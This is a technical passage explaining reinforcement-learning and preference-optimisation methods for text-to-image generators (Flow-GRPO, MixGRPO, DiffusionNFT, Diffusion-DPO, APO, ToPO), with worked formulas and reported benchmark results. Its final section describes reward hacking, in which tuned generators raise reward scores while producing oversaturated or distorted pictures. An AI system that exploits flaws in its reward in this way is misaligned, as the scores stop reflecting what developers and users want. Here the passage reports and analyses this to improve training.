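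$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Suppose the generator makes four pictures of the doctor and patient, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average $\bar r$ is 0.5, so the scores differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squares of these differences are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, and the square root of 0.05 is about 0.224. Dividing each difference by 0.224 gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps behind the last two pictures more likely and those behind the first two less likely, and it gives the first and last pictures three times as much weight as the middle two.

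Scores of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, so four nearly identical pictures can change the weights as much as four very different ones, even when the scores differ only because of noise in the reward model. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no training signal. In *ExploreNet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by generating 16 pictures per prompt and training on eight. Learning was fastest with the eight whose scores were most widely spread and slowest with the eight whose scores were least spread.

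Flow-GRPO puts the advantages into a clipped objective, which training maximises:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(w_t^i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t^i,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $w_t^i$ is the probability of step $t$ of picture $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and $\delta$ is the clipping range. For the picture with advantage 1.34, the objective grows as its steps become more likely, until $w$ reaches $1+\delta$. For the picture with advantage −1.34, it grows as $w$ falls, until $w$ reaches $1-\delta$. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty when an update moves $w$ in the wrong direction, for example by making a bad picture's steps more likely. As in DPOK, the KL term at each step is a multiple of a squared difference,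 here between the tuned and original models' velocities.

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 NVIDIA A800 GPUs, with 24 pictures per group. They trained a separate version for each goal. One goal came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects in pictures made from prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". Another was to draw a sign with specified words on it. The next table gives their results out of 100. The text row is for the version trained on signs, and the other rows are for the version trained on GenEval's goals.

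| Test | Original | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63 | 95 |
| GenEval, counting | 50 | 95 |
| GenEval, position | 24 | 99 |
| GenEval, right colour on the right object | 52 | 86 |
| Accuracy of text on signs | 59 | 92 |
| Drawing five or six objects after training on two to four | 13 | 48 |
| T2I-CompBench++, position in the plane | 28.5 | 54.5 |
| T2I-CompBench++, colour | 79.9 | 83.8 |
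| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 73.4 | 72.4 |

The GenEval gains are large, but the training prompts came from GenEval's own templates and the reward came from the same kind of automatic check as the test. The figure of 95 therefore mainly shows how well the method can optimize for a goal that software can measure. T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, better reflects general improvement, which was large for position, small for colour and absent for texture. A third version, trained on PickScore, raised that score from 21.72 to 23.31.

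Removing the KL penalty had little effect on the target score. The GenEval version still reached 95, but a separate measure of image quality dropped from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, quality fell only to 4.01, although training took longer.

People noticed a smaller improvement than the benchmark scores indicate. Li, Han and colleagues trained the same generator with Flow-GRPO on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, and its score rose from 0.24 to 0.50. They then asked three annotators to compare pictures from the original, the Flow-GRPO version and their own improved version. The original won 37.7 per cent of its comparisons and the Flow-GRPO version won 45.0 per cent, with ties counting as half a win.

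### One reward for many steps

Flow-GRPO's objective uses the same advantage $A_i$ for every step of a picture, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. Suppose the early steps place the doctor and patient well, but noise in a late step gives the doctor a sixth finger, and the picture scores below its group's average. The update then discourages all the steps, including the ones that produced the good arrangement. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Good arrangements do score better on average, so the mistakes tend to cancel out, but only over many pictures.

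McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, argue that only a small part of each update raises the reward. The noise at each step is independent, so even in a successful picture, the noise at roughly half of the steps may have made the result worse. Reinforcing the noise from every step pushes the network in directions unrelated to the reward. They blame this for a drift in visual style that they saw in Flow-GRPO's pictures for every prompt they tried, and for the grid-like artefacts that appeared after long training.

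The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers on Flow-GRPO and its relatives since mid-2025, and many of them address this problem. DenseGRPO estimates the contribution of a single step. A flow-matching model can roughly predict the final image from any half-finished one, so the method scores the prediction before and after the step and credits the step with the difference. This assumes that a reward model trained on finished images can judge rough ones. TreeGRPO and BranchGRPO avoid that assumption by letting several images share their early steps and then branch, so differences between their final scores must come from the steps after the split. Sharing steps also saves computation. According to the survey, TreeGRPO trained 2.4 times as fast, and BranchGRPO cut training time by 55 per cent compared with DanceGRPO, another method that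 adds noise throughout the sampling process.

A simpler remedy limits the randomness to a few steps. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the random sampler for only four of 25 steps and the ordinary deterministic one for the rest. All the pictures in a group start from the same noise, so they are identical until this window of four steps begins, and any difference in their scores arises in those steps. The model needs updating only on the steps in the window. The window starts at the noisiest steps, which settle the layout, and moves one step towards the finished picture every 25 training iterations.

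On the open generator FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO's standard setting, which updates 14 steps, took 291 seconds per iteration and raised the ImageReward score from 1.09 to 1.44. MixGRPO, which updates four steps, took about 150 seconds and reached 1.65. When Li, Cui and colleagues restricted DanceGRPO to four steps, it was as fast as MixGRPO but reached only 1.34, so MixGRPO's better score comes from where it puts the randomness. A faster variant of MixGRPO keeps the window on the earliest steps and uses a more efficient solver for the later ones. It took 83 seconds and still reached 1.62, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the layout stage.

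ImageReward was one of the scores used in that training, so the team ran a fairer test in which they trained on HPSv2.1 alone. ImageReward rose to 1.40 with MixGRPO, compared with 1.14 with DanceGRPO. They also ran MixGRPO on the 80-billion-parameter HunyuanImage-3.0, using 512 GPUs.

Flow-GRPO adds the same amount of noise to every part of the compressed image, although changing some parts rearranges the scene and changing others alters only fine detail. For ExploreNet, Li, Han and colleagues trained a second network to set the amount for each part, rewarding it when the scores in a group varied widely. The GenEval2 score rose to 0.57, compared with 0.50 for Flow-GRPO. Raising the noise by the same average amount everywhere lowered the score to 0.44 in a single run, so the benefit came from how the noise was distributed. With eight pictures per prompt, ExploreNet did better than Flow-GRPO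 with 24. The second network is as large as the generator and adds computation for each picture during training, but developers can discard it afterwards.

### Learning from the finished picture

The methods so far all train on the steps the generator took to make a picture. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) trains on only the finished picture. It mixes the picture with fresh noise, as in pretraining, and trains the network to predict velocities that lead towards good pictures and away from bad ones. It needs neither step probabilities nor a random sampler.

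Getting a network to move away from something takes some care, because a loss that simply rewards error has no lower limit. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) sets out the construction that DiffusionNFT uses. Let $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the velocity predicted by the frozen copy that generated the pictures, and $b$ a positive number. The method defines two velocities on opposite sides of it:

$$v^{+}=(1-b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}}+b\,v_\theta,\qquad v^{-}=(1+b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}}-b\,v_\theta$$

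With the reward $r$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss for a picture $x$ and fresh noise $\varepsilon$ is

$$r\,\big\|v^{+}-(x-\varepsilon)\big\|^2+(1-r)\,\big\|v^{-}-(x-\varepsilon)\big\|^2$$

The target $x-\varepsilon$ is the velocity that leads to this picture. If $r$ is 1, only the first term counts, and the network's prediction $v_\theta$ moves towards the target. If $r$ is 0, the second term moves $v^{-}$ towards the target, and since $v^{-}$ is the mirror image of $v^{+}$, $v_\theta$ moves away from it. Both terms are squared errors, so the loss cannot fall below zero.

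Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, show that this loss belongs to a simpler family:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\,\big\|v_\theta-(x-\varepsilon)\big\|^2+\beta(r)\,\big\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{anc}}\big\|^2\Big]$$

In this version $r$ can be negative. If the group-relative advantage is used as $r$, the doctor picture that scored 0.8 pulls the network toward it with weight 1.34, and the one that scored 0.2 pushes the network away just as strongly. The second term keeps the network near an anchor velocity $v_{\mathrm{anc}}$, such as the original model's, and works much like a KL penalty. Expanding the squares in DiffusionNFT's loss gives this formula with $2r-1$ as the weight, so a picture with a reward of 0.5 has zero weight.

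Choi and colleagues explain why velocity-matching targets are less noisy. After a good picture, Flow-GRPO moves the network towards the next noisy image in the recorded path, which depends partly on chance. Velocity matching moves it towards the finished picture that earned the reward. It also lets the program generate pictures with a fast deterministic sampler, without storing the intermediate images. In their tests on image and video generators, velocity matching equalled or beat the path-based methods. It removes the noise from the random steps, but each picture still has only one score, so if a sixth finger lowers that score, training also discourages the picture's good arrangement.

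McAllister and colleagues partly fix that by comparing pairs of pictures. They generate two pictures from the same starting noise, with just enough randomness to make the details differ. They subtract one picture from the other, multiply the result by the difference in reward, and adjust the velocity at every step in that direction. If the second picture matches the first except for a sixth finger, and scores 0.2 lower, the subtraction leaves only the area around the hand, and the negative reward difference turns the update towards the picture with five fingers. The arrangement of doctor and patient is the same in both pictures, so it cancels out and the update doesn't penalize it. The team call this finite difference flow optimization, because it estimates the effect of a change by comparing two nearby points.

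The method assumes that changing the half-finished image changes the final one in a similar way. McAllister and colleagues can construct cases where this fails, but argue that it holds well enough for real generators. On a reward combining PickScore with a check against the prompt, Flow-GRPO with 40 steps needed 19 times as much GPU time as their method to reach a given level, and Flow-GRPO with 10 steps needed 5 times as much. They also replaced the reward model with a team member, who compared 3,200 pairs of newly generated images over about four hours. The generator trained on these choices as they were made, and its images visibly improved.

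The drop from 19 to 5 is a reason to read all such figures carefully. *DiffusionNFT* reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO, but such comparisons depend on the number of steps, the reward and the settings used for the older method. The methods differ less in final quality than in speed. When Li, Cui and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several methods on the same three scores, DiffusionNFT finished slightly ahead of Flow-GRPO on ImageReward (1.49 against 1.46) and PickScore, and behind it on HPSv2.1 (0.313 against 0.331).

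### Passing the reward's gradient through the generator

All these methods treat the reward model as a black box that returns a number. But most reward models are neural networks, so a developer can calculate how the score would change if any pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can carry this information from the score to the pixels and back through the denoising steps to the image generator's weights. The developer can then work out from a single image how to adjust the weights to raise its score, whereas reinforcement learning has only the score and has to try random variations.

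Passing the reward's gradient back through every step is difficult because there are so many steps. Fan and colleagues rejected this approach for DPOK because it requires keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory, and because the gradient can become unstable over a long chain. Existing methods shorten the chain. According to McAllister and colleagues, ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, applies the gradient at one randomly chosen step, while DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) applies it to the last few. Training only the last steps would be a good way to correct a sixth finger, but it gives little control over where a person stands in the image, because earlier steps have already determined that.

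McAllister and colleagues tested which part of the procedure causes the problem. Their full method scored 84.3 on a separate test of how well pictures match their prompts. The score was almost the same, at 83.7, when they replaced the difference between two pictures with the reward model's true gradient but still applied it directly to every step. It fell to 68.8 when they carried that gradient back through the sampling steps. The drop therefore came from passing the gradient through the chain, rather than from the gradient itself. This does not count against ReFL or DRaFT, which avoid the full chain by design. At least for this generator and reward, exact gradients offered no advantage over comparing two pictures.

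Backpropagation is also impossible for some useful rewards that reinforcement learning can use. An object detector's count of giraffes changes only in whole numbers, and a person's choice between two pictures has no gradient.

### Generators that predict tokens

An autoregressive generator already chooses each token at random from a list of probabilities, so it needs none of the workarounds in this section. Pictures for the same prompt vary without added noise, and the probabilities that the update needs are available from the start. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The clipped objective stays the same, with tokens in place of denoising steps. If the new weights raise a token's probability from 0.020 to 0.022, then $w$ is 1.1. The KL penalty needs no special derivation. For LlamaGen, the program would compare the tuned and original probabilities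 of all 16,384 codebook entries at each position. A transformer can calculate these probabilities for every token of a finished picture in one pass, whereas a diffusion model needs a separate pass for each step it updates. The Janus-Pro models that Hong and colleagues tuned with different rewards are autoregressive.

The credit problem remains, because plain GRPO gives all 256 tokens of a LlamaGen picture the same advantage. Diffusion works from the broad layout down to the details, so methods such as MixGRPO can concentrate on the stage that matters most. A generator that works row by row has no such stages. If it draws the doctor's hand badly near the bottom of the picture, the update also discourages the well-drawn face at the top, even though the hand came later and cannot have affected the face.

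For a unified model, the method depends on how the model produces images. Models like Chameleon generate text and image tokens in one sequence, so a single update can cover a written plan and the image that follows it. Models like BAGEL need two kinds of update because they assign probabilities to text tokens but generate images by diffusion.

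## Learning from pairs of images without a reward model

Every method in the previous section needs new pictures throughout training and a score or judgement for each one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both by training the generator directly on stored pairs of pictures in which someone preferred one to the other. A developer would otherwise use the same data to train a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed DPO for language models of up to 6 billion parameters in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it matched or beat reinforcement learning at writing summaries and replies.

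### From a reward to a ratio of probabilities

DPO starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective given earlier. With $p^*$ for the ideal tuned model, it reads

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible output for the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

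$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The reward therefore depends on how many times more likely the ideal model makes the output, plus a term that is the same for every output to that prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so the term with $Z(c)$ cancels. Call the preferred output $x^w$ (the winner) and the rejected one $x^l$ (the loser), and write $\sigma(z)$ for $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss for one pair is

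$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the generator's own log-ratio in place of the score. Suppose tuning has made the preferred picture of the doctor twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives the preferred picture an 80 per cent chance of winning. With $\beta=0.1$, the chance is only 53 per cent, so training keeps widening the gap between the two.

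Rafailov and colleagues proved that under mild assumptions this log-ratio can represent any reward, apart from a per-prompt constant that makes no difference. Each update also gives more weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers removed this weighting, the language model could start producing degenerate text.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that no theorem links a decrease in the loss to an increase in expected reward.

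### Diffusion-DPO

The program can calculate both ratios from the token probabilities for an autoregressive generator, but it cannot do this for a diffusion model. In 2023, Wallace, Dang and colleagues developed a workaround called Diffusion-DPO. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of this method.

Diffusion-DPO compares the probabilities of whole denoising paths instead of finished pictures. The training data contain no paths, so the program makes up a plausible one by adding random noise to the stored picture, as in pretraining. A path's log-probability is a sum over its steps, which allows the program to sample a single noise level for each pair. Strictly, this gives an upper bound on the loss, and training lowers the bound. Each step follows a normal distribution of fixed spread, so the comparison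 comes down to how accurately the network predicts the noise. For each picture, define the change in squared error since tuning began:

$$d(x)=\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\big\|^2-\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

A negative $d$ means that the tuned network predicts the noise in this picture better than the frozen copy does, and the method treats this as a sign that the picture has become more likely. The loss is

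$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,d(x^w)-d(x^l)\,]\big)$$

where $\beta$ now includes some constants and a weight for the noise level.

For example, the frozen copy's average squared error might be 0.1000 on each of two pictures of the doctor and patient. Before tuning, both changes in error are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the error has fallen to 0.0996 on the preferred picture, a change of −0.0004, and risen to 0.1002 on the rejected one, a change of 0.0002. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −0.0006. With $\beta=2000$, a common setting, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 1.2, the implied chance that the preferred picture wins is 77 per cent, and the loss is 0.26. $\beta$ has to be this large because the errors barely change.

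The training pairs came from the second release of Pick-a-Pic. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which followed the same procedure, reports 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts after removing ties, which made up about 12 per cent of the comparisons. Wallace's team released tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used automatic scores to compare the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the untuned model. The tuned version won 76 per cent of comparisons by PickScore, 70 by HPSv2, 64 by ImageReward and 58 by CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its text. The PickScore result is the least independent, since PickScore was trained on an earlier release of Pick-a-Pic.

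People may see a smaller difference between Diffusion-DPO and the untuned model on SDXL, though the evidence is indirect. In a blind study by Xu and colleagues, 16 participants compared pictures from the researchers' own method, ToPO, with those from other versions of SDXL. They chose ToPO's in 66.0 per cent of comparisons with the untuned model and 63.3 per cent of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO. If Diffusion-DPO were far better than the untuned model, participants should have chosen ToPO's pictures much less often over Diffusion-DPO's.

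### When the preferred picture gets worse

The loss falls as the gap between the two errors widens, even if the error on the preferred picture rises. In the worked example, suppose the errors rise to 0.1010 on the preferred picture and 0.1022 on the rejected one. The gap has doubled and the loss has dropped to 0.09, but the network's errors on both pictures are now larger than before tuning.

Fu and colleagues observed this in practice. As they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, both errors drifted upwards while the gap widened, and long runs produced oversaturated colours and artefacts in the textures. The trouble comes from the part of each update that raises the error on the rejected picture. If $g^w$ and $g^l$ are the gradients of the two errors and they point in similar directions, raising one error also raises the other. The remedy is to multiply the rejected picture's part by a factor $\lambda$.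 To a first approximation, the error on the preferred picture does not rise as long as

$$\lambda\le\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}$$

If the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 2, the rejected picture gets at most half its usual influence. If the bottom is zero or negative, the two aims do not conflict and no limit applies. Calculating the limit from the gradients of all the weights made training about 72 per cent slower, so Fu and colleagues used the gradients at the network's output and added a safety margin, which took almost no extra computation.

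Their ImageReward scores for one set of prompts also include supervised fine-tuning on the preferred pictures alone:

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred pictures | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.62 | 1.03 |

Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate the preferred pictures worked better than learning from pairs, with or without the safeguard. Training SDXL to imitate them made its scores worse, probably because many pictures in Pick-a-Pic are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 can make but no better than SDXL's own. SDXL can still learn from a comparison when neither picture is good enough to imitate.

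The safeguard's large gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not be typical. When Wang and colleagues tested the same methods, also on prompts from HPSv2, the safeguard raised the ImageReward score only from 0.34 to 0.39.

Wang and colleagues trace the loss of quality to the squared error. Most possible grids of pixel values don't look like anything, and natural pictures occupy a thin, curved region among them. A change within this region might turn the doctor's head, while a change that leaves it distorts the face. Squared error treats both kinds of change alike. In a small demonstration, they trained a diffusion model to place points on a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then tuned it to prefer one half of the circle. DPO moved the points to the preferred half but also pushed many of them off the circle.

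Their method, anisotropic geometry-aware preference optimization (APO), measures an error $\delta$ as

$$\|\delta\|^2+\lambda\,\|J^{\top}\delta\|^2$$

The matrix $J$ describes how quickly the frozen network's prediction changes when the noisy picture changes slightly, and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the extra term. Directions of rapid change tend to lead out of the region of natural pictures, so errors in those directions count for more. Because $J$ would be enormous, the program estimates the extra term without building it, by adding a small random change to the noisy picture and running the frozen network once more.

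APO trained for 900 steps, where Diffusion-DPO usually takes about 2,000. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, that cut the training time on one A100 GPU from 206 hours to 113. The Fréchet inception distance, used here as a statistical measure of how much the generated pictures differ from real photographs, fell from about 20 to 16.65 during training with APO but rose with ordinary DPO. Forty people rated pictures from the SDXL versions and favoured APO for realism in 78 per cent of comparisons. On automatic measures, APO scored higher than its strongest rival, LPO, a method that evaluates individual denoising steps, in only 52 to 54 per cent of comparisons.

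### Noise that does not belong to the picture

Diffusion-DPO's made-up paths cause a different problem for flow matching. A flow-matching generator makes each picture from one sample of noise, but preference datasets don't include that noise. So during tuning, the program draws new noise and trains the network on a path that the generator never took to that picture.

In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated two pictures for each of 20,000 prompts and stored the starting noise with each picture. Because rectified-flow generators follow nearly straight paths from noise to picture, a point on the line between the two is a good estimate of an intermediate image. The loss is otherwise the same as in Diffusion-DPO, with velocities in place of noise predictions. They also use a larger $\beta$ for pairs with a clear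 winner and reduce $\beta$ later in training.

On the FLUX.1-dev generator, tuning took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 422 for Diffusion-DPO, not counting the time spent generating 40,000 pictures. The GenEval score rose from 65 to 69 out of 100, compared with 66 for Diffusion-DPO. The stored noise explains only part of the improvement. On HPSv2.1, Diffusion-DPO scored 30.84. Adding the stored noise raised the score to 31.08, varying $\beta$ alone raised it to 30.96, and doing both raised it to 31.71.

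HPSv2.1 also determined the winner of every training pair. The method therefore uses a reward model even though it avoids reinforcement learning, and its high HPSv2.1 score partly reflects training on labels from the same model.

### Credit spread over the whole picture

A preference applies to a whole picture, but the reason for it may lie in one small part. Xu and colleagues use the example of a robot that should have the number 42 on its chest. Someone may prefer one picture because the number is legible, but Diffusion-DPO also trains on differences in the background, pose and light. It also spreads the update evenly over noise levels, so it has the same credit assignment problem as reinforcement learning.

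ToPO, short for token-oriented preference optimization, finds the relevant places using the frozen copy of the generator. It adds the same noise to both pictures at four noise levels and compares the frozen network's errors at each location. A large difference shows that the network responds to the two pictures differently there. Irrelevant changes, such as different wallpaper, can also produce a large difference, so ToPO also uses the cross-attention layers, which link words in the prompt to parts of the picture. Locations tied to words on which the two pictures differ, such as "42", get more weight in the loss.

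In the blind study, participants preferred ToPO to Diffusion-DPO for visual appeal in 70.7 per cent of comparisons and for faithfulness to the prompt in 65.3 per cent. On SDXL, ToPO averaged 61.7 on GenEval, against 59.2 for Diffusion-DPO, but a separate test of composition showed no difference. ToPO's measured lead was larger on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Xu and colleagues started that run from a version fine-tuned on preferred pictures, which was already well ahead of the released Diffusion-DPO model.

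They also tested whether the weights have to be in the right places. PickScore was 21.24 with equal weights everywhere, 21.38 with ToPO's weights shuffled at random, and 21.54 with the weights in their proper places. Nearly half of the gain remained after shuffling, which suggests that it doesn't all come from finding the relevant parts of the image, such as the number on the robot's chest. However, ImageReward fell from 0.81 to 0.74 when they shuffled the weights. Each figure comes from a single run.

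### Fixed pairs or fresh samples

Tuning on stored pairs is often called offline, and tuning on pictures that the current model has just made is called online. A single offline update takes little computation. Diffusion-DPO runs the tuned and frozen networks once on each picture of a pair, four runs in all. In the online Flow-GRPO setup described earlier, the generator makes 24 pictures for a prompt in 10 steps each, so the network runs at least 240 times before it learns anything from that prompt. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), reinforcement learning also has to keep several large models running. Diffusion-DPO does need many pairs, however. Fu and colleagues used 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, almost five passes through the whole dataset.

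Stored pairs go out of date as the generator changes. *SAIL* (2026) describes this as a growing divergence between the model's behaviour and its training data. If the generator has stopped drawing doctors with six fingers, another thousand pairs that penalise six fingers teach it little, and they may not show any of the mistakes it makes now.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared fresh and stored pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With fresh pairs, DPO beat the original model in 82.5 per cent of comparisons by the Human Preference Score, against 69.8 per cent with stored pairs. The gap was smaller by PickScore, at 77.4 against 73.3 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning did better with stored pictures, winning 80.7 per cent of comparisons by the Human Preference Score against 46.6 per cent with fresh ones, because the stored pictures were better than those the model quickly made.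 Fresh samples are better for finding the model's own mistakes, but stored ones can include pictures the model cannot yet make.

Neither approach is reliably stable. Online training can optimize for errors in the reward model, and offline training can make the model worse at generating both pictures in a pair even as the loss improves. New pairs also need to be labeled by a person or a model. Some methods use the tuned model itself, since its log-ratio serves as a reward, but its mistakes can then feed back into its training.

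The choice also affects which goals a developer can train for. With reinforcement learning, a developer can train for any goal that software can check, as Flow-GRPO did with GenEval's tasks. Lu and colleagues' offline method, trained on general preferences, raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's GenEval score only from 68 to 73. A developer using stored pairs to train for a goal like "exactly four giraffes" would first need pairs in which only one picture gets the count right.

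### What released models use

*JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese retailer JD built a unified model that joins an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to a 16-billion-parameter diffusion transformer. For image generation, the team pretrained the transformer at three increasing resolutions, continued on a strictly filtered subset, and then fine-tuned it on a few thousand annotated examples, mainly to improve written text and multiple views of the same object. Finally, the team applied Flow-GRPO with one reward model for aesthetics and another for match to the prompt.

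The fine-tuning stage already contains strong preferences. Annotators scored candidate pictures 50 per cent on aesthetics, 30 per cent on density of information and 20 per cent on purity of style. A single object on a plain background got zero for density, so a simple portrait of a doctor against a white wall would start at a disadvantage, even if a user wanted one.

For editing, the team used DiffusionNFT instead. Gemini 3 Flash scored how well each edit followed the instruction and whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, and HPSv3 scored naturalness. A low score for following the instruction limits the total score, because a model could otherwise do well on consistency by changing nothing. This stage raised the score on GEdit, an editing benchmark scored out of 10, from 8.09 to 8.28 for English instructions and from 7.75 to 8.13 for Chinese ones. The English gain came almost entirely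 from better instruction following, while visual quality stayed at about 8.1.

No stage of this recipe uses DPO on stored pairs. Qwen-Image-2.0 and Wan-Image also use reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. One test on a unified model suggests why developers might not choose plain DPO. Fu and colleagues applied it to Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model, using about 33,000 pairs. The model's score on ImgEdit, an editing benchmark marked out of 5, rose only from 4.00 to 4.01. With their safeguard, the score reached 4.11.

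These published recipes contain little about safety. Song and colleagues removed sexual and similarly unsuitable images from the training data, but they describe no safety stage in post-training, and none of their rewards measures harm. An attractive, accurate picture of something harmful could score well on both rewards for image generation. The published recipe for Qwen-Image-2.0 has the same gap. Lu and colleagues used a toxic-text filter to discard about 16 per cent of their candidate prompts, including requests that could have taught a generator to prefer a harmless picture. Developers may do safety work that they leave out of their reports, and a company that hosts a model can block pictures after they are generated. But someone who runs downloaded weights without those checks has only the safeguards trained into the model.

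## What goes wrong when a preference score is pushed too far

Preference tuning that goes too far can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the pictures get worse. The generator can also end up making only the kind of picture that scores highest, even when every score is fair.

A slight difference in scores is enough to remove variety, as with the male and female doctors earlier. Suppose a generator makes bright and dark portraits of an old fisherman equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.8. By Bradley and Terry's formula, about 55 per cent of people would pick the bright one. Under the earlier reweighting formula, the ideal tuned model makes bright portraits $e^{0.2/\beta}$ times as common as dark ones. With $\beta=0.1$, bright portraits are 7.4 times as common and make up 88 per cent of the output. With $\beta=0.02$, they are about 22,000 times as common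 and make up more than 99.99 per cent.

Many training runs leave out the KL penalty altogether. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe what happens then with an equation from evolutionary theory. If $w_k$ is the share of pictures of kind $k$ and $\bar r_k$ is their average score, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big)$$

A kind of image that scores above the current average becomes more common, which raises the average, so the other kinds need a higher score to keep their share. In the fisherman example, the ratio of bright to dark portraits grows as $e^{0.2t}$. With a smaller score gap, the dark portraits would still vanish, but later. Real training usually stops before then, and a network cannot adjust each share independently, so the equation gives only the direction of change.

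### Scores that rise while pictures get worse

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of several rewards. One was the Human Preference Score (HPS), and another used the object detector Grounding DINO to check for the requested objects. A third, ORM, came from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. A fourth combined HPS with the detector.

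Each reward mainly raised scores of its own type. Training with HPS raised predicted aesthetic quality but lowered measures of match to the prompt, and the pictures became oversaturated, with vivid backgrounds. The scores in that run collapsed soon after step 1,200. The detector and ORM made objects match the prompt better, but the scenes became plain, with the object in the middle, where a detector can easily find it. Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier but did not fix the oversaturation.

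Structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets and doubled limbs, appeared under every reward. One picture merged a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with artefacts for the same prompt. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. ImageReward did so in 68 per cent, and a widely used aesthetic predictor in 42 per cent. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, presumably because it still recognises objects, such as handbags, when they are warped.

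Their remedy, ArtifactReward, scored 80 per cent. It prompts an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether a picture contains artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. A program collects the pictures that the model misjudges under the current wording, uses a language model to analyse the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that work best. One resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate style. About 200 labelled pictures were enough. The comparison favours ArtifactReward somewhat, because it is the only one of these rewards built for this distinction.

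The next table shows what adding it to training did for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on the WISE benchmark.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
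| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
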